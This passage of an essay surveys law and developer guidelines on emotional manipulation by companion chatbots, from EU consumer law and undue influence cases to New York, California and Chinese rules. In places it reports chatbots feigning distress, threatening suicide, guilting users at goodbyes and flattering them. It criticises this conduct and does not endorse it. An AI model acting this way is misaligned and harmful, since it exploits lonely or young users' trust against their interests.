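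Helen might still lose, because the directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, and Martin took care to apply none. The directive also requires that he knew of her misfortune. If a program picks out widows and Martin never asks how it chooses them, he can say he didn't know. Under the AI Act, the effect can be enough even if he didn't know.

An annex lists practices that are always unfair. One is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if she doesn't buy. This is a guilt trip, and the ban applies even when the statement is true. Another is giving her the impression that she can't leave the premises until she signs a contract. Companion apps use tactics that resemble both practices, though neither clause was written with chatbots in mind.

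The directive covers only "transactional decisions", but in 2021 guidance the Commission interpreted the term to include a decision to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, staying in a conversation could also count, and a company that earns money from attention can break consumer law by keeping someone online, even if that person never pays for anything.

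### Undue influence and relationships of trust

Common-law courts have long been willing to undo gifts and contracts made under another person's undue influence. The claimant can prove that the other person put improper pressure on her, but she often doesn't need to. If she placed trust and confidence in him, and the transaction is too large or strange for the relationship to explain it, an English court will infer undue influence unless he can show that she decided freely. Evidence that she took independent advice helps him. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the court assumes that one party had influence over the other.

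In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave almost everything she owned to its superior. The sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The judges didn't think the superior had wanted the money for herself, but they held that the gifts were open to challenge because of the power she had over the sisters. The claimant lost only because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

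This doctrine is the legal counterpart of Greenspan's idea that relationships have terms. It explains why Walter's therapist has to be more careful than his old friend, even when they use the same words. It also fits the vulnerability account, since a court can find undue influence without finding a lie or a threat. But judges look for a suspicious transaction as well as a trusting relationship, so an ordinary birthday present from a patient to her doctor is safe.

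An Australian case, *Louth v Diprose* (1992), is closer to the companion that threatened suicide. A solicitor was infatuated with a woman who didn't return his feelings. She told him she was about to lose her home and would kill herself, and he bought her a house. The trial judge found that she had manufactured the crisis, and the High Court agreed that she couldn't keep the house. It relied on a related doctrine, unconscionable dealing, which applies when one party knowingly takes advantage of another's special disadvantage. The court was willing to treat infatuation as such a disadvantage.

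A user who spent thousands of pounds to win back a companion chatbot that acted offended might build an argument on these cases. She would have to persuade a court that her trust in the chatbot, or her infatuation with it, put her at a disadvantage against the company. Even if she succeeded, these doctrines only undo transactions, so a court could order the company to return her money but could not restore the time she had given to the chatbot.

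### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that existing law leaves too much manipulation unregulated. In his 2025 work, he defines manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition fits the trickery account, although its emphasis on reflection also resembles the view that manipulation bypasses reason.

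His Kantian objection is that manipulation, like lying, insults people's dignity and denies them agency. His welfarist objection is that people usually know more about their own tastes and circumstances than outsiders do, so when a manipulator replaces their choice with his own, they tend to end up with something that suits them less well. This argument applies to goodbyes, since a user who says goodnight knows whether she has to get up at six and the developer doesn't.

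Sunstein concludes that both Kantians and welfarists should accept a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about a legal right, pointing out that even lying isn't generally illegal and that a general ban on manipulation could be too vague and too broad. A ban on every influence that doesn't engage people's reflection might cover perfume advertisements, frightening warnings on cigarette packets and a friend who cries while asking for help. People couldn't tell in advance what was legal, and a government could use the ban against political speeches it disliked.

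He would therefore begin with practices in which manipulation amounts to a kind of theft, because it takes people's money or time without their real agreement. Obvious targets include hidden fees and subscriptions that take one click to start but a long phone call to cancel. A rule against these is easy to understand and enforce. It also does not cover many other things, including Alder, because Alder does not trick anyone.

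### Rules for companion chatbots

Legislators in the United States have mostly followed Sunstein's approach of banning or requiring specific things. New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires the operator to state at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that the user "is not communicating with a human" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) also requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

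New York's notice is meant to correct the false belief that a companion is a person, so it fits the account of manipulation as trickery. It does little for users who already know what they are talking to. For example, the woman whose companion threatened to kill itself was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a person.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including "meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was, and must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured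 by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 contains no rule about emotional appeals or engagement. A California legislative analysis of an earlier version describes a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement, but the ban isn't in the law that passed.

California's second law goes much further, but only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July.

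From then on, operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from doing a long list of things to them. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The items most relevant to emotional influence are:

- "Discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently"
- "Encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support"
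- claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human"
- "Using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

Together, these clauses cover feigned distress, guilt-inducing goodbyes and quarrels that end at a paywall. A curiosity hook might count as discouraging a break, though an operator could dispute that. The clause about emotional support is closest to the vulnerability account, because a chatbot can encourage a child to rely on it using only honest, gentle words. The clause about flattery is closer to the trickery account, because its test is whether the situation warrants the praise.

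The law also limits engagement directly. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can talk to a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send notifications or, generally, carry memories from one conversation into the next. A company gains less from a chatbot that pressures a child not to leave if the session ends after an hour anyway. But the limits are crude, because they cut off helpful conversations as well as harmful ones.

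The law doesn't entitle an adult like Nora to any of these protections. But Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. An operator that doesn't check ages would therefore have to give Nora most of these protections too. Eichen and Leong also expect the law to apply to some general-purpose chatbots.

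China regulates emotional dependence more broadly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which five government bodies published on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They ban providers from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners (CGTN, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that led the authorities to act. A commentary in Just Security contrasts the Chinese rules with American state laws, which centre on children and suicide prevention, and urges the United States to treat emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

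The draft rules that China released in December 2025 covered AI products that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought this phrase could cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The draft told providers of emotional companionship not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and to stop promptly when users asked. Although the clause isn't law, it shows that a short rule about goodbyes can protect adults without requiring proof of harm, loneliness or intent.

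### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Developers can be stricter than the law. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This rule would permit a frank warning about a dangerous drug but not a wistful goodbye. It is close to Noggle's standard that an emotion should fit the facts and bear on the decision.

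The constitution also tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, which is closer to Rudinow's and Barnhill's accounts. It adds a version of the disclosure test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour but may not have it manipulate users against those users' interests.

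Anthropic says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It doesn't treat all reliance as bad, and judges it by whether the person would approve of it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for this, while helping her find support elsewhere. These rules would suit Birch, which wants Nora to see her friends. Alder would have to give up its reason for choosing the warm assistant.

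In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to steer users by psychological manipulation or be sycophantic. In October 2025 the company added a section on users' ties to the wider world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

The rule against psychological manipulation resembles the means accounts. The section on users' ties is closer to the vulnerability account, because it applies even when the model's replies are honest.

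In practice, the two companies' rules may often lead to the same reply. If a lonely man asks to keep talking at three in the morning, OpenAI's 2025 rules would require the model to avoid anything that could isolate him further. Under Anthropic's rules, it would have to consider whether he would, on reflection, approve of these late nights. Both models might talk for a while and mention how late it is.

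Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, and the rule was still in place when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April.

Rules for a model's replies also don't govern how its developer chooses between versions. Alder could adopt either company's text in good faith, train its assistant to follow it fully, and still pick whichever warm, honest version kept lonely users talking longest. To prevent that, Alder would need a rule for its own managers about what they may measure and reward.

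Adam's Law requires independent audits, which should make it harder for an operator to ignore its own rules. The auditor reports on whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. But an operator can have a policy on breaks, and staff who follow it, while its chatbot still pleads with children to stay. An auditor could easily check for this by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did.
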